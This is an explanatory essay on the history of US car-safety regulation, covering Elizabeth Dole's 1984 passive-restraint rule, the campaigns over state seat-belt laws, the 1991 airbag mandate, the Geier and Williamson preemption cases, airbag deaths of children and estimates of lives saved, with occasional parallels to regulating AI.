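State Farm would not promise discounts for cars with passive restraints until it had seen their effect on claims. NHTSA tried to use this against the company by saying that its own doubts about the rule were similar. State Farm replied that it expected losses to fall and was unsure only by how much. That answer was reasonable, but the company was still more willing to have carmakers and their customers pay for the restraints than to risk its own money on the forecast.

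Insurers were unusually effective opponents of the carmakers. The benefits of a safety rule are spread across millions of drivers, most of whom will never have a serious crash, so few of them would pay for a lawsuit. For an insurer covering many drivers, those small risks add up. Insurers also had money for economists and lawyers, and claims data they could use to challenge the carmakers' figures. Supporters of an AI rule may have more trouble finding such an ally, because it is harder to trace an insurance claim to a conversation with a chatbot than to a car crash.

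### From writing rules to ordering recalls

State Farm made it harder to repeal a rule, but the same standard of review makes it hard to issue one. Mashaw and Harfst count ten court challenges to NHTSA's rules between 1968 and 1978, of which the agency lost six. Carmakers could sue before anyone had tried to comply, and judges often wanted evidence that a technology worked in real use. NHTSA could seldom provide that evidence for technology it was trying to bring into existence.

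Recalls fared much better in court. NHTSA could establish a defect by showing that more than a handful of safety-related parts had failed. It did not have to identify the cause or show that anyone had been hurt. A failure could count even if owners had misused the part, as long as the misuse was foreseeable. NHTSA's recalls covered about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980.

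Mashaw and Harfst argue that the agency adapted to what judges and politicians would accept. When it returned to rulemaking around 2000, it mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing or planning to install. They think the turn to recalls served safety poorly. Recalls fix defects, and a 2008 federal study attributed only 2.4% of crashes to vehicle failure, whereas a good standard can protect people whatever causes the crash.

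Their account is plausible, but ten cases are a small sample, and the count ends just before NHTSA won the challenges to Adams's rule in 1979. Other scholars dispute the broader claim that court review has slowed American rulemaking. In State Farm, the justices stopped an agency from abandoning a safety rule, which does not fit a simple story of judges obstructing such rules. It is safer to conclude that strict court review favours whatever rule is already in force, which helps a safety agency only after it has issued a rule and successfully defended it.

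### Regulations and executive orders

An executive order, a president's written instruction to the government, has much less protection. President Biden signed one on AI on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that also revoked dozens of others.

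Nobody could sue on the ground that Trump had failed to consider alternatives, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the law that provides for arbitrary-and-capricious review. Courts can still block an executive order that exceeds the president's powers, but a president can withdraw a predecessor's order without giving reasons.

The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reporting duty permanent, but had not finished it when Biden left office. If it had finished the rule, the new administration would normally have had to propose a repeal, take comments and defend its reasons in court. Although the reporting duty did not set a standard for AI behaviour, a rule that did would also be harder to repeal once finished.

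Later decisions have changed how much protection a regulation gets. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency need not show that its new policy is better than the old one. The agency needs only good reasons for the new policy, but it must explain more if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy. The decision moved the law somewhat towards Rehnquist's position.

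State Farm still has force. In 2020 the Court relied on it to stop the Department of Homeland Security from ending a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, because the department had not considered ending the programme's benefits while keeping its protection from deportation. The programme had begun with a departmental memorandum, so State Farm can sometimes protect even an agency policy that is not a formal regulation.

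In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that bases an AI rule on a vague older law is now more likely to lose when companies sue. A new administration can also argue that such a rule was never lawful, which may be easier than showing it was bad policy. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to look for regulations that conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions and to repeal them without public comment where the law allowed.

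Under a 1996 law, Congress can cancel a recent regulation without satisfying the State Farm test. It needs only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorises it.

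## The 1984 rule that set airbags against seat-belt laws

In July 1984, after the Supreme Court sent the passive-restraint requirement back to the Department of Transportation, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole restored it but promised to cancel it if states with two-thirds of the US population passed belt-use laws by April 1989. This gave carmakers that wanted to avoid the requirement a strong reason to campaign for belt laws. About half the states had passed one by early 1987, but few if any of the laws met Dole's conditions. The requirement took effect, and Americans got both belt laws and airbags.

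### A requirement with a trapdoor

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration published the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection*, in the Federal Register on 17 July 1984. It required each carmaker to put passive restraints in 10% of the cars it built from September 1986, 25% from September 1987, 40% from September 1988 and all of them from September 1989. Companies could use airbags, automatic belts of either kind, or anything else that passed the crash test.

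To encourage airbags, the rule counted a car as one and a half cars during the phase-in if it protected the driver automatically without a belt. A company building a million cars a year could therefore meet the initial 10% requirement with 100,000 cars with automatic belts or about 67,000 with airbags. This credit narrowed the cost gap, but airbags remained more expensive. The department had estimated that airbags would add $320 to the cost of a car, and automatic belts $80, or $180 if motorized. Spread over one and a half cars, the airbag estimate came to about $213 per car counted. Carmakers expected an airbag to cost around $800 before the credit.

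Insurers and consumer groups called the promise to cancel the requirement the "trapdoor". Qualifying laws in the sixteen most populous states would have been enough to open it, which would have ended the requirement in the other 34 states as well. The D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Elizabeth Dole* (1986) sets out the conditions. A state's law counted only if it:

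- made everyone in the outer front seats wear a belt whenever the car was moving forward;
- excused people only for medical reasons;
- fined each offender at least $25;
- let courts reduce the damages of an injured person who had not worn a belt;
- came with programmes to encourage compliance and to evaluate the law;
- took effect by 1 September 1989.

The department argued that belt laws would save lives quickly and at almost no cost. To compare the options, it estimated how many deaths each would prevent in a year, beyond those that belts already prevented with 12.5% of people wearing them. Albaum reproduces the figures, which assume that every car on the road has the equipment.

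| Option | Belt use assumed | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags alone | none | 3,780 | 6,190 | 8,630 |
| Airbags with lap and shoulder belts | 12.5% | 4,570 | 6,830 | 9,110 |
| Automatic belts | 20% | 520 | 750 | 980 |
| Automatic belts | 70% | 5,030 | 6,270 | 7,510 |
| Belt-use laws in every state | 40% | 2,830 | 3,220 | 3,590 |
| Belt-use laws in every state | 70% | 5,920 | 6,720 | 7,510 |

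On the middle estimates, each extra percentage point of belt use would save about 117 lives a year (6,720 ÷ 57.5). Belt laws in every state would save as many lives as airbags in every car if about 65% of people obeyed them. But the rule would drop its automatic-restraint requirement if belt laws covered only two-thirds of the population. If belt use didn't change among the other third, it would have to reach about 92% in the states with laws to match airbags.

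So the department had good reason to want belt laws, particularly because airbags would take a decade or more to reach most cars on the road, but much less reason to give up passive restraints in exchange. Insurers had urged it to pursue both. Judge Abner Mikva of the D.C. Circuit later complained that the department had answered the insurers' argument with one indirect sentence in a fifty-page document.

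James Burnley, Dole's deputy, told Albaum that the officials working on the rule thought the White House would like an emphasis on state action. He also said that Dole herself wanted airbags in cars, and thought the worst outcome would be automatic belts in every car, because people could disable them so easily. Dole has never said whether she expected enough states to pass seat-belt laws to cancel the federal requirement. Jerry Mashaw, the Yale law professor, told Roos that the rule was "an ingenious compromise".

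### The carmakers' campaign for belt laws

Carmakers had been recommending belt-use laws for years as an alternative to airbags. After Dole's decision they founded a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, and paid for a campaign in the state legislatures. FEE's *The Fraud of Seat-Belt Laws* (2002), an essay by an opponent of the laws, puts the lobbying group's spending at $93 million by 1992, based on a campaign group's summary of Traffic Safety Now's tax filings. An opponent's editorial in USA Today (1996) gave a figure of $100 million. Both numbers come from people who wanted the campaign to look large, but they are plausible because Americans bought about 10 million new cars a year, and even the cheapest automatic belts would have cost about $800 million annually.

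Senior executives, including Lee Iacocca, who now ran Chrysler, lobbied legislators in person. One Illinois lawmaker said he had not seen a bill so heavily lobbied in a long time. Some people accused General Motors of threatening not to build its new Saturn factory in any state without a belt law. GM called the accusation "absolutely ridiculous". In *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*, Nader claimed that GM's chairman, Roger Smith, was privately boasting that he would win over enough states within a year.

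In Gallup polls, 78% of Americans in 1977 and 75% in 1982 opposed a $25 fine for not wearing a seat belt. In a 1984 poll, 65% opposed belt-use laws. David Hollister, who introduced a belt bill in Michigan, received hate mail comparing him to Hitler. But the department could point to recent surveys in Michigan, Delaware and Ohio in which most people supported a law, and nearly every state had already passed such a law for small children.

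Marist Poll describes a study that carmakers commissioned in 1985, in which 86% of Americans said seat belts saved lives but only 41% said they used them, so ignorance was not the main obstacle to belt use. Even the 41% overstated actual use, since observers that year saw only 21% of drivers in 19 cities wearing a belt.

### Laws that did not count

When Dole announced the rule, New York had just passed the first state belt-use law. By September 1986, twenty states with 60% of the population had one, according to the D.C. Circuit. By March 1987 the share was about 70%, according to *State of New York v. Elizabeth Dole*, a brief the Department of Justice filed with the Supreme Court. That was above the rule's two-thirds threshold, so if every law had counted, the passive-restraint requirement would have been in serious danger.

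But apparently none of the twenty laws met all the conditions, though New York's might have qualified for a waiver that Dole had offered for early laws. New Jersey, for example, set a maximum fine of $20. Illinois barred courts from reducing the damages of people who had not worn a belt. Missouri set a $5 penalty, according to teaching notes from LSU Law.

Some of these shortcomings were deliberate. Insurers and safety groups wanted belt laws without losing passive restraints, so they lobbied for laws that would not count towards cancelling the federal requirement. California's legislature went furthest. It added a clause, which its supporters called a "poison pill", that would revoke the state's belt law if the department ever counted it. James Fitzpatrick, a lawyer who represented State Farm, said his firm had proposed the idea.

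Another explanation, given in the USA Today editorial, is that legislators kept fines low because their constituents disliked the laws. Both explanations are probably right. California's provision had no other purpose, but a $5 fine could have suited both an insurer and a reluctant legislator.

Public resistance mattered. Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts's Seat Belt Law* describes a broadcaster's revolt against a law that let police issue $15 fines from January 1986. By the end of that year, Massachusetts and Nebraska had both repealed their seat-belt laws. Compromise also weakened the laws that survived. At the end of 1986, only 8 of 25 states let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. The others allowed a fine only if an officer had stopped the car for something else. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that belt use was higher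 in states where police could stop drivers just for being unbelted.

Soon after Dole announced the rule, State Farm sued over the clause that would cancel the passive-restraint requirement if enough states passed seat-belt laws meeting its conditions. The D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether the clause was lawful because it seemed unlikely ever to take effect, but said the insurers could return to court if Dole relaxed the conditions. The judges also rejected New York's argument that she should have required airbags or belts that did not detach. The department refused to say whether particular state laws met its conditions. Burnley and Diane Steed, who ran NHTSA, said they wanted to let events run their course and get as much safety as possible from both belt laws and passive restraints. The department's silence was useful because a clear answer either way would have given one side less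 reason to keep lobbying.

The deadline of 1 April 1989 passed almost unnoticed. Because too few people lived in states with qualifying laws, every 1990 car had to have passive restraints.

### Belt use from 14% to 79%

Many of the laws were weak, but they raised belt use. CDC reports that use in New York rose from 16% to 57% within four months. It later slipped to 46%, and use fell similarly in other states after the first months. In early 1987, belt use in states with laws ranged from 23% in Kansas to 75% in North Carolina.

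The national figures come from two federal surveys. Until 1991, observers counted drivers in 19 cities. From 1994, observers recorded a nationwide sample of people in cars and light trucks, so the two halves of the table are not exactly comparable.

| Year | Belt use | Who the observers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 14% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1985 | 21% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1986 | 30% | Drivers in 19 cities |
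| 1987 | 42% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1989 | 46% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1991 | 51% | Drivers in 19 cities |
| 1994 | 58% | National sample |
| 1996 | 61% | National sample |
| 2000 | 71% | National sample |
| 2003 | 79% | National sample |

Automatic belts also raised belt use. In 1987, 99% of drivers with motorised belts that could not be disconnected wore them, as did 95% of drivers with motorised belts that could be. For automatic belts without a motor, the figure was 77% or 83%, depending on the design. At the time of the 1981 repeal, NHTSA had feared that as few as 15% of people might use automatic belts. That now looks far too pessimistic, even though state laws were pushing up belt use by 1987 and use of every type of automatic belt had fallen by 1991.

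### How airbags became a selling point

Carmakers mostly chose automatic belts in the first years of the phase-in. Several things then made airbags more attractive, starting with a concession that Ford requested.

Front-passenger airbags were harder to design than driver airbags, partly because they could endanger children sitting close to them. In October 1984 Ford asked NHTSA to accept cars with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary manual belt for the passenger. NHTSA agreed for the phase-in period, but counted each such car as one car, without the extra half credit. Drivers accounted for about three-quarters of front-seat deaths, so the concession gave up less protection than it might seem.

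In June 1986 Ford asked NHTSA to extend the arrangement beyond the phase-in. The company said it had too few engineers to solve the problems with passenger airbags while redesigning every model for 1990, and that without more time airbags might disappear. With an extension, it expected to put driver's airbags in most of its American-made family cars. Steed suggested that Ford first talk to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose board, which included Albaum, decided to support the company. Joan Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety thought Ford was exaggerating the problems to save money. In March 1987 NHTSA extended the arrangement to September 1993, as the Institute had recommended.

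Few customers were buying airbags yet. Ford offered a driver's airbag on the 1986 Tempo and Topaz for more than $800, and by February 1987 it had sold 749 cars with one. Buyers had to place a special order, and dealers were unenthusiastic. Donald Petersen, who ran Ford, wrote to every dealer and temporarily cut the price to $295. Ford's experience resembled GM's in the 1970s, but Ford was trying harder and had a federal deadline to meet.

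The government's order for 5,000 Fords with driver's airbags gave the industry business when it had few other customers, and let people see airbags work. Reports from these cars, from police cars retrofitted with airbags and from Mercedes-Benz said that the bags inflated when they should and that drivers had minor injuries or none. There were too few crashes to prove much statistically.

In May 1988 Iacocca announced that Chrysler would be the first American carmaker to make driver's airbags standard equipment. He had spent years attacking airbags, first at Ford and then in his autobiography. Chrysler advertised his change of position with the headline "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" A month later Ford said it would fit airbags for both front seats in every 1989 Lincoln Continental. Insurers also encouraged airbags. USAA offered policyholders $300 for choosing one, and State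 Farm, which had refused to promise discounts before it saw claims data, now gave 20% off some cover for a driver's airbag.

On 12 March 1990, two Chrysler LeBarons hit each other head-on in Culpeper, Virginia. Both had airbags, and both drivers walked away, although only one had been wearing a seat belt. Chrysler featured the crash in a large television campaign. Helen Petrauskas, who handled safety regulation at Ford, thought that news stories about survivors did more to create demand than any company's marketing. She may well be right, but the survivors needed cars with airbags, and the 1984 rule had helped put those cars on the road.

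Carmakers sold about 500,000 cars with driver's airbags in the 1989 model year and 2.3 million, or 27% of new cars, in 1990. By 1994, airbags were in 91% of car models. Abeles found that costs fell sharply as production rose, and that adding airbags had little effect on how many cars or which kinds people bought.

### The law of 1991

Four senators introduced a bill to require airbags by name. One of them was Brock Adams, who had issued the 1977 passive-restraint rule as transportation secretary. The bill drew little debate. The carmakers' trade association did not oppose the bill's aim but objected to naming a technology instead of setting a performance standard. It also asked for more time, which Congress granted. President George H. W. Bush signed the requirement into law on 18 December 1991 as part of a large transport act.

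The law required airbags and manual belts for the driver and front passenger in all new cars, and in all light trucks by the 1999 model year. It ended the option of automatic belts, which few buyers had liked. By the 1995 model year, almost every new car had a driver's airbag and 90% also had one for the passenger. Only 18% of new light trucks had passenger airbags, so the law probably made the most difference there.

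### Would the market have delivered airbags anyway?

The economists Fred Mannering and Clifford Winston argued in 1995 that consumer demand had driven the spread of airbags, and that the market would have supplied them without a mandate. A good deal of evidence supports them. Airbags spread in Europe in the early 1990s without any requirement. Volvo introduced side airbags on its 1995 models, and other companies followed, also without a requirement. In the United States, most cars had driver's airbags before the 1991 law's requirement took effect.

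But American carmakers were responding to regulation as well as demand. From September 1989 they had to put a passive restraint in every car. A company that chose an airbag saved the cost of an automatic belt, so the extra price of the airbag was lower than it would have been without the rule. Ford and GM had both offered airbags when no rule required them in ordinary cars, and hardly anyone bought one. Ford also told NHTSA in 1986 that airbags might disappear without the right regulatory treatment. Ford stood to gain from that treatment, but other carmakers and the airbag suppliers supported its request.

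Europe also doesn't show what would have happened without American regulation. Albaum thinks good experience with airbags in the United States created the demand elsewhere, and the dates fit, because European interest grew rapidly in about 1990 and 1991. Mercedes-Benz had been selling airbags in Europe since 1980, but they stayed in expensive cars.

Airbags would probably have become common eventually, because people liked them once they had seen them work, but it is unclear how much later. Mannering and Winston have a much stronger case against the 1991 mandate than against Dole's rule. Buyers decided which passive restraint succeeded, but that rule required carmakers to offer one.

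### Did the pursuit of airbags delay belt laws?

In a 2001 New Yorker article, Malcolm Gladwell argued that American safety campaigners, including Haddon and Nader, put so much faith in passive protection that they neglected the seat belt, which would have saved more lives sooner. Other countries passed belt laws and enforced them. In October 1994, 92% of Canadian drivers wore belts, compared with 58% of Americans in cars and light trucks.

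The department's middle estimate was that 70% belt use would prevent about 6,700 more deaths a year than the 1984 level of use. If campaigners could have achieved that ten years earlier, their mistake led to tens of thousands of deaths. Gladwell's argument also gets some support from events in 1985 and 1986, when insurers and safety groups worked to keep state laws from meeting federal conditions that included a higher fine.

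It is less clear that campaigners could have won belt laws in the 1970s. More than three-quarters of Americans opposed fining people for not wearing belts, and in 1974 Congress abolished the grants meant to encourage belt laws. Carmakers said they preferred these laws to airbags, but they did not spend heavily on promoting them until Dole's rule gave them a reason to. One state had a belt law when she announced the rule, and twenty had one two years later. The threat of passive restraints therefore led states to pass belt laws sooner, at least in the 1980s.

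Gladwell's argument is most convincing as a criticism of treating airbags and seat-belt laws as competing options. Both sides treated them that way for fifteen years, and Dole wrote that approach into a regulation. The result was better than the rule's design warranted, because lobbyists on opposite sides each won half of what they wanted.

### When a choice of devices blocks a lawsuit

Dole's rule also protected carmakers from some lawsuits because it left them a choice of devices. The 1966 Act preempted state vehicle standards but preserved common-law liability, which left open whether an injured person could sue a company for choosing one permitted device over another.

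Alexis Geier was driving a 1987 Honda Accord in Washington, D.C., when she hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but the car had no airbag, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) she argued that this made its design negligent. Honda had broken no federal rule, because only 10% of its cars that year had to have any passive restraint.

The Supreme Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer accepted that the Act's liability provision generally preserved lawsuits, but held that a lawsuit could not go ahead if it would obstruct the purpose of a federal rule. He found that Dole had deliberately sought a mix of devices, introduced gradually. The government had given similar reasons in its 1987 brief, which argued that people would accept airbags more readily if they could buy a car with a different device. A jury verdict that every such Honda should have had an airbag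 would have worked against Dole's plan.

Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that Dole's percentages were minimums and that nothing stopped a company from installing airbags sooner. That is a strong point, because the extra credit for airbags shows that Dole wanted more of them. Stevens also objected that the department had never formally announced that it meant to displace state law.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on crash while wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan. Her husband and daughter, who were wearing lap and shoulder belts, survived. A 1989 version of Standard 208 had let carmakers choose either type of belt for that seat. California courts dismissed the family's claim because of *Geier*, but all eight justices who took part allowed it to proceed.

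Breyer, who also wrote this opinion, explained that in 1989 NHTSA had allowed the cheaper belt mainly because it did not think shoulder belts in those seats were worth the cost, not because it wanted to preserve a variety of belts. Agencies make that kind of judgement in nearly every standard, so if it were enough to block a lawsuit, the Act's provision on liability would mean very little. The government also told the Court that it saw no conflict between the lawsuit and the rule.

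A federal standard that offers a choice therefore blocks a lawsuit only if preserving that choice was an important aim of the standard. This test can be hard to apply because regulators usually have several reasons for leaving a choice, and cost was one of Dole's. Both cases reached the Supreme Court more than a decade after the relevant rule, so judges had to work out from old documents what officials had intended. An agency that writes a standard with options, for cars or chatbots, can prevent much of this uncertainty by stating whether it wants companies to remain free to choose or is only setting a minimum.

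## Lives saved and children killed by required airbags

Airbags killed 52 people in the United States in 1997, 31 of them children. Most people killed by airbags were in crashes so slow that they would probably have survived without one. Standard 208 was partly to blame because it required carmakers to protect an unbelted man of average size in a 30 mph crash, which took a forceful bag. But airbags were saving many more people than they killed, and the outcry led to better airbags rather than repeal of the requirement.

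### A bag built for an unbelted man

An airbag must inflate very fast to fill before an unbelted person reaches the steering wheel or dashboard. A seat belt holds people back, so the bag can be gentler. Albaum reports that GM's Holden cars in Australia, where more than 90% of people wore belts, had weaker bags that seemed to work well. American carmakers, by contrast, had to pass the crash test with an unbelted dummy.

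An airbag pushes hardest as it begins to inflate. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) describes two ways it can kill someone who is almost touching it. The cover can hit them as the bag breaks out, or the bag can mould itself around them and then snap into its full shape. The victims differed in age, height and weight, but all were very close to the bag when it inflated.

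A rear-facing infant seat in the front of a car puts a baby's head next to the dashboard. A child without a belt slides forward when the driver brakes, and short drivers tend to sit near the wheel. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 183 children killed by passenger airbags and eight by driver airbags. The 183 included 138 who were unrestrained or improperly restrained and 29 in rear-facing seats. Airbags also killed 92 drivers, including 58 who were not wearing a belt and 33 women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches.

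Some of the children killed were properly strapped in. In September 1995 a five-month-old girl died in California after a crash that changed the speed of the Toyota Camry she was riding in by less than 10 mph. Her infant seat was secure but had been placed in front of an airbag.

The test did not use dummies the size of a child or a small woman, so a bag that would kill someone that size could still pass. But the rule did not dictate every feature that made bags dangerous. It set no speed at which a bag had to go off, and most went off in crashes of about 10 mph, when few people needed them. Mercedes and BMW already sold bags whose trigger speed depended on whether the person was wearing a belt. Carmakers could also set the bag further back in the steering wheel, or change how it folded and tore open. They made more of these changes as the deaths mounted, so both the rule and the carmakers'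 design choices were partly to blame.

### Everyone had been warned

By 1972, tests sponsored by GM had shown that airbags were a danger to children, and carmakers cited this danger when they argued against a mandate. The carmakers were right, but they weakened their warnings by saying more than once that they had solutions. In the 1980s, Ford used the problem to win more time for passenger airbags. When the extension ended, airbags were popular, and the risk to children didn't lead any company to keep them off the market.

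In 1992 the carmakers' trade association asked NHTSA to require a label warning that an airbag could kill someone close to the steering wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety opposed the request, partly because sitting close to the wheel was dangerous in any crash. That was true, but it was a poor reason to leave out the warning. The Institute had fought for airbags for two decades, which may have made it slow to publicise their faults.

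NHTSA estimated that by November 1996 airbags had saved 1,500 drivers and killed 19. On the passenger side, they had saved 164 people and killed 32, 31 of them children. A month earlier, the agency had released a study estimating that passenger airbags raised the risk of death for children under 13 by 13.5%. Albaum notes that the press release omitted this figure.

| Year of crash | Children killed by airbags | Adults killed by airbags | Total |
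|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| 1996 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| 1997 | 31 | 21 | 52 |
| 1998 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 1999 | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| 2000 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| 2001 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2002 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 2003–2008 | 31 | 14 | 45 |
| All years | 191 | 105 | 296 |

These are NHTSA's figures from January 2009. Investigators sometimes found a case years after the crash, so counts made earlier are lower. Albaum's counts, from October 2003, fall from 53 in 1997 to 6 in 2002. Albaum also gives a total of 41 children killed by January 2004, which must be a mistake, because NHTSA had confirmed 92 by April 2000.

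The table leaves out deaths from defective Takata inflators, which led to a recall of about 67 million vehicles. Mueller's *Airbags* counts 23 confirmed American deaths. The bags that killed children in the 1990s, by contrast, were mostly working as designed.

### Moving children to the back seat

NHTSA first warned parents about putting rear-facing seats in front of airbags in December 1991, before it had confirmed any child's death. Warnings alone did not solve the problem. In a survey published in early 1996, three-quarters of households knew that a rear-facing seat should not go in front of an airbag, but 23% of parents had put an infant seat in the front.

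That year carmakers, insurers, airbag suppliers and safety groups pledged almost $10 million to a joint campaign that told parents to put children in the back seat and lobbied for stricter enforcement of belt laws. According to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, the share of parents who thought children aged eight or under could safely ride in front of an airbag fell from 78% in 1996 to 18% by 2002.

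Crash records from Florida, Maryland and Utah confirm that many parents changed their behaviour as well as their answers to pollsters. Between 1995 and 2001, the share of children riding in front fell from 26% to 8% among those up to age three, from 33% to 19% among those aged four to seven, and only from 39% to 35% among those aged eight to twelve.

This was a much better result than belt advertisements achieved in the early 1970s. Frightening news stories reinforced the message, which asked parents to protect a child rather than themselves. A parent who always straps a baby into the back also has fewer decisions to make than a driver who must remember a belt on every trip. The shift to the back seat was smallest among older children, who could choose a seat and argue about it.

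### Weaker bags and a switch

In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers replace the barrier crash test with unbelted dummies with a sled test, which the carmakers' association had recommended. The sled slowed the dummy over a longer time than a barrier did, so a weaker bag could pass. Most American models had these weaker bags by 1998.

The Center for Auto Safety and a group of parents whose children had died in airbag deployments opposed weakening the bags because they feared that more unbelted adults would die. NHTSA shared this fear but went ahead anyway. Ricardo Martinez, the doctor who ran the agency, later told Albaum that "we were willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children". It was unusual for a safety agency to accept such a trade-off openly, but the choice was defensible because adults can protect themselves by wearing a belt, while babies cannot choose where they sit.

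The trade-off turned out to be much milder than NHTSA had feared. By late 1999 the agency had found no significant change in overall death rates, and in 2003 a panel of industry, government and safety experts reported that most analyses showed a small increase in the bags' effectiveness. The improvement for children was much larger. Passenger airbags killed 33 children in 1997 models and nine in 1998 models, although there were more of the 1998 cars. Parents were also changing their habits over those years, so the new bags do not explain the whole drop.

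A switch to turn the bag off was more contentious. In January 1997 NHTSA proposed letting owners have their airbags disconnected on request. Most members of the public who wrote in favoured the idea, but nearly every organised group opposed it, and the heads of the big carmakers and insurers jointly protested to the transportation secretary. Brian O'Neill, who ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, was one of the few exceptions. He thought few people would benefit from disconnecting a bag, but that pressure to repeal the airbag requirement might become overwhelming if owners didn't have the option.

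The final rule that November allowed a switch only if NHTSA approved the owner's request. Owners had to state that they or their passengers belonged to an at-risk group, such as drivers who could not sit at least ten inches from the wheel. By October 1999, when more than 75 million vehicles in the country had airbags, the agency had approved 57,183 requests and knew of only 11,195 installations. These figures understate demand because some dealers refused to fit switches for fear of lawsuits. Even so, far fewer people got a switch than had said they wanted one.

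### Twenty-five or thirty miles an hour

In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to require airbags that protected people of different sizes, belted or not, with less risk to children. The agency's new tests used dummies representing children aged one, three and six, a small woman and an average man. Carmakers could pass the tests for children with an airbag that either stayed off when a child was in danger or inflated gently enough not to cause serious injury.

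The main dispute was over the unbelted barrier test, which NHTSA proposed to bring back at 30 mph. Carmakers, the Insurance Institute and the National Transportation Safety Board wanted 25 mph or another milder test. They feared that companies would go back to more forceful bags to pass the 30 mph test, because a crash at that speed carries 44% more energy than one at 25 mph (30² ÷ 25² = 1.44). The Institute also argued that unbelted people in severe crashes mostly died because they were thrown from the car or crushed by it, which a stronger bag would not prevent.

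Public Citizen, the Center for Auto Safety and the bereaved parents' group wanted a 30 mph crash test. They thought the law required protection for both unbelted adults and children, and that bags with more than one level of force could provide it. They asked why carmakers were not recalling the cars that had passed the old test if that test really made bags deadly. This was a good question, but it did not show that every company could build the better bags in time.

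NHTSA chose a crash-test speed of 25 mph in May 2000 and called the decision interim. It reasoned that it should favour the people airbags had been killing while the evidence was uncertain. It also noted that most vehicles built for the sled test could pass at 30 mph, so the lower speed probably gave up less protection than its critics feared. The rule covered all new light vehicles by September 2007. By the end of 2008, NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in 2004 or later models.

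### Why the mandate survived

The severity of the harm clearly did not determine which requirement survived. Congress banned the seat belt interlock, which annoyed and stranded drivers, but when airbags killed children, it kept the requirement and ordered improvements.

The popularity of airbags is part of the explanation. In an October 1996 poll, after months of bad publicity, 65% of respondents wanted airbags for both front seats in their next vehicle, 13% wanted one for the driver only, and 18% wanted none. News stories about crash survivors had also earned airbags public goodwill that the interlock never had.

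The carmakers had also changed sides since 1974. By 1996 they were advertising airbags, had built them into nearly every model, and were paying for a campaign to keep people confident in them. Parents could also remove most of the danger by putting their children in the back seat, whereas drivers with a faulty interlock had to call a mechanic.

NHTSA tried to prevent a backlash. It explained the weaker bags by writing that bags which killed children "place the concept of airbags at risk", even if they saved lives overall. It allowed switches for the same reason. The agency had also cited fear of public anger in 1981, but to justify repealing a rule rather than amending one. The concessions were sensible, although the popularity of airbags and the carmakers' support probably did more to prevent a backlash. Two cases are too few to separate these causes.

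### How well airbags work

NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 11,347 drivers and 2,620 front passengers by January 2004. Over the same period they had killed 264 people, or about one for every 53 they saved. The most recent NHTSA total that Mueller reports is 70,059 lives saved through 2019, including 4,330 in 2019.

Nobody can count these survivors directly. Analysts start with the people who died in cars with airbags and work backwards. If airbags prevent a share *e* of deaths, then each remaining death implies

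lives saved = *e* ÷ (1 − *e*).

Every 100 deaths in cars with airbags imply about 12 lives saved if *e* is 11%, but about nine if it is 8%. Small changes in method can therefore move the total by thousands. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) credited airbags with saving 2,790 lives in 2017, and the agency's later figure for 2019 is more than 50% higher. Two more years of new cars can't explain an increase that large, so the calculations probably differ.

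Airbags turned out less effective than their supporters had promised. In 1984 NHTSA assumed that an airbag alone would cut front-seat deaths by 20–40%, but in 2001 it measured a 14% cut in driver deaths. The forecast for airbags with lap and shoulder belts was 45–55%, and the measured figure was within that range, at 51%. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection in Passenger Vehicles* (2025) still gives 14% for people without belts, and 11% for people with them. GM's engineers had guessed 18% for airbags alone in 1973, which was closer than NHTSA's 1984 estimate.

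A lap and shoulder belt cuts the risk of death in the front of a car by 45%, while an airbag alone cuts it by 14%. By these measurements, belts save as many lives as airbags alone once about 31% of people wear them (14 ÷ 45). GM's figures had implied 58%. In the 19-city counts, belt use among American drivers passed 31% in 1987. From then on, airbags were worth having mainly as an addition to belts.

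At first, passenger airbags were less cost-effective than driver airbags. John Graham, a risk analyst at Harvard, called them unacceptable in March 1997, when they were killing more children than they saved. But he calculated that if every child rode restrained in the back, the airbags' cost per unit of health gained would fall by about three-quarters. Most families with small children then did roughly that.

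### Did safer cars make drivers take more risks?

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that federal standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that drivers balance the risk of a crash against the benefits of going faster or paying less attention, so some will drive less carefully if crashes become less dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation, or offsetting behaviour. Peltzman thought the standards had saved some people in cars but caused more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

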